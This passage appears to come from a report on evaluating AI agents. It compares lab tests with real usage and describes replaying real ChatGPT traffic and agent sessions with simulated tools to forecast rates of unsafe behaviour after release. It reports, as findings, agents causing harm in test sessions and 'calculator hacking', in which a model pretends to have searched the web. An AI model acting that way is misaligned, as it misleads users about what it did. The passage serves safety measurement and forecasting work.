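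Anthropic compared this with its own records of Claude Code from around the start of 2026. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two measures differ because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish the same task in minutes. Real turns also end when the user interrupts or the agent asks a question. The gap therefore doesn't show that people used only a seventh of what the model could do. Anthropic does think that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, but it also relies on other evidence, such as rising success rates among its own staff.

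A test without a user can overstate an agent's failure rate. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a test with nobody to answer, it would have to guess. When Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only actions the task called for, the five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks under this supervision, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

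People supervise agents less strictly in practice than a laboratory test may assume. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, often let it act without asking for approval, so a test with a perfect supervisor would understate the risk they face.

Laboratory tasks can be harder or easier than real ones. Evaluators look for difficult cases, which raises the failure rate, whereas much real work consists of small edits. But real sessions can run far longer than most tests, which gives an agent more chances to encounter a hazard or lose track of an instruction. The replications by Wang and colleagues stopped after 10 to 26 turns, while the cybersecurity runs that reached real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to sessions of thousands of turns.

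### Evaluations built from real traffic

Evaluators who replay real traffic don't have to estimate how often each hazard occurs. Williams and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Because the sample is random, each situation appears about as often as in real use, so the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate after release. OpenAI could check that forecast once the model was released.

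The replay's advantage over difficult test prompts is clearest when those prompts produce no failures. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer on OpenAI's challenging extremism prompts, but in real use the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The replay predicted an increase, although it greatly underestimated its size.

Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. Among unsafe-content categories whose rates changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Overall, however, the replays were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replays are therefore most useful for large changes in behaviour, when warnings matter most.

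The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

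Agent sessions are harder to replay because each step depends on files and services that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools when it replayed coding sessions by its own staff. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, earlier tool responses and read-only versions of some services.

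As a check on the result, a judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders can do a rougher version of this by replaying public data. Replaying WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private traffic. WildChat consists of chats, so this result may not apply to agents with access to company systems.

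Before switching to a new model, a deployer could replay its own agent logs with both the old model and the new one. It would need to replay both so that errors in the simulated tools affected both. If it replayed 20,000 sessions and found 40 harmful actions with the new model and 10 with the old one, it would have good reason to delay the switch. For very rare failures, it would still need tests that create the hazard on purpose.
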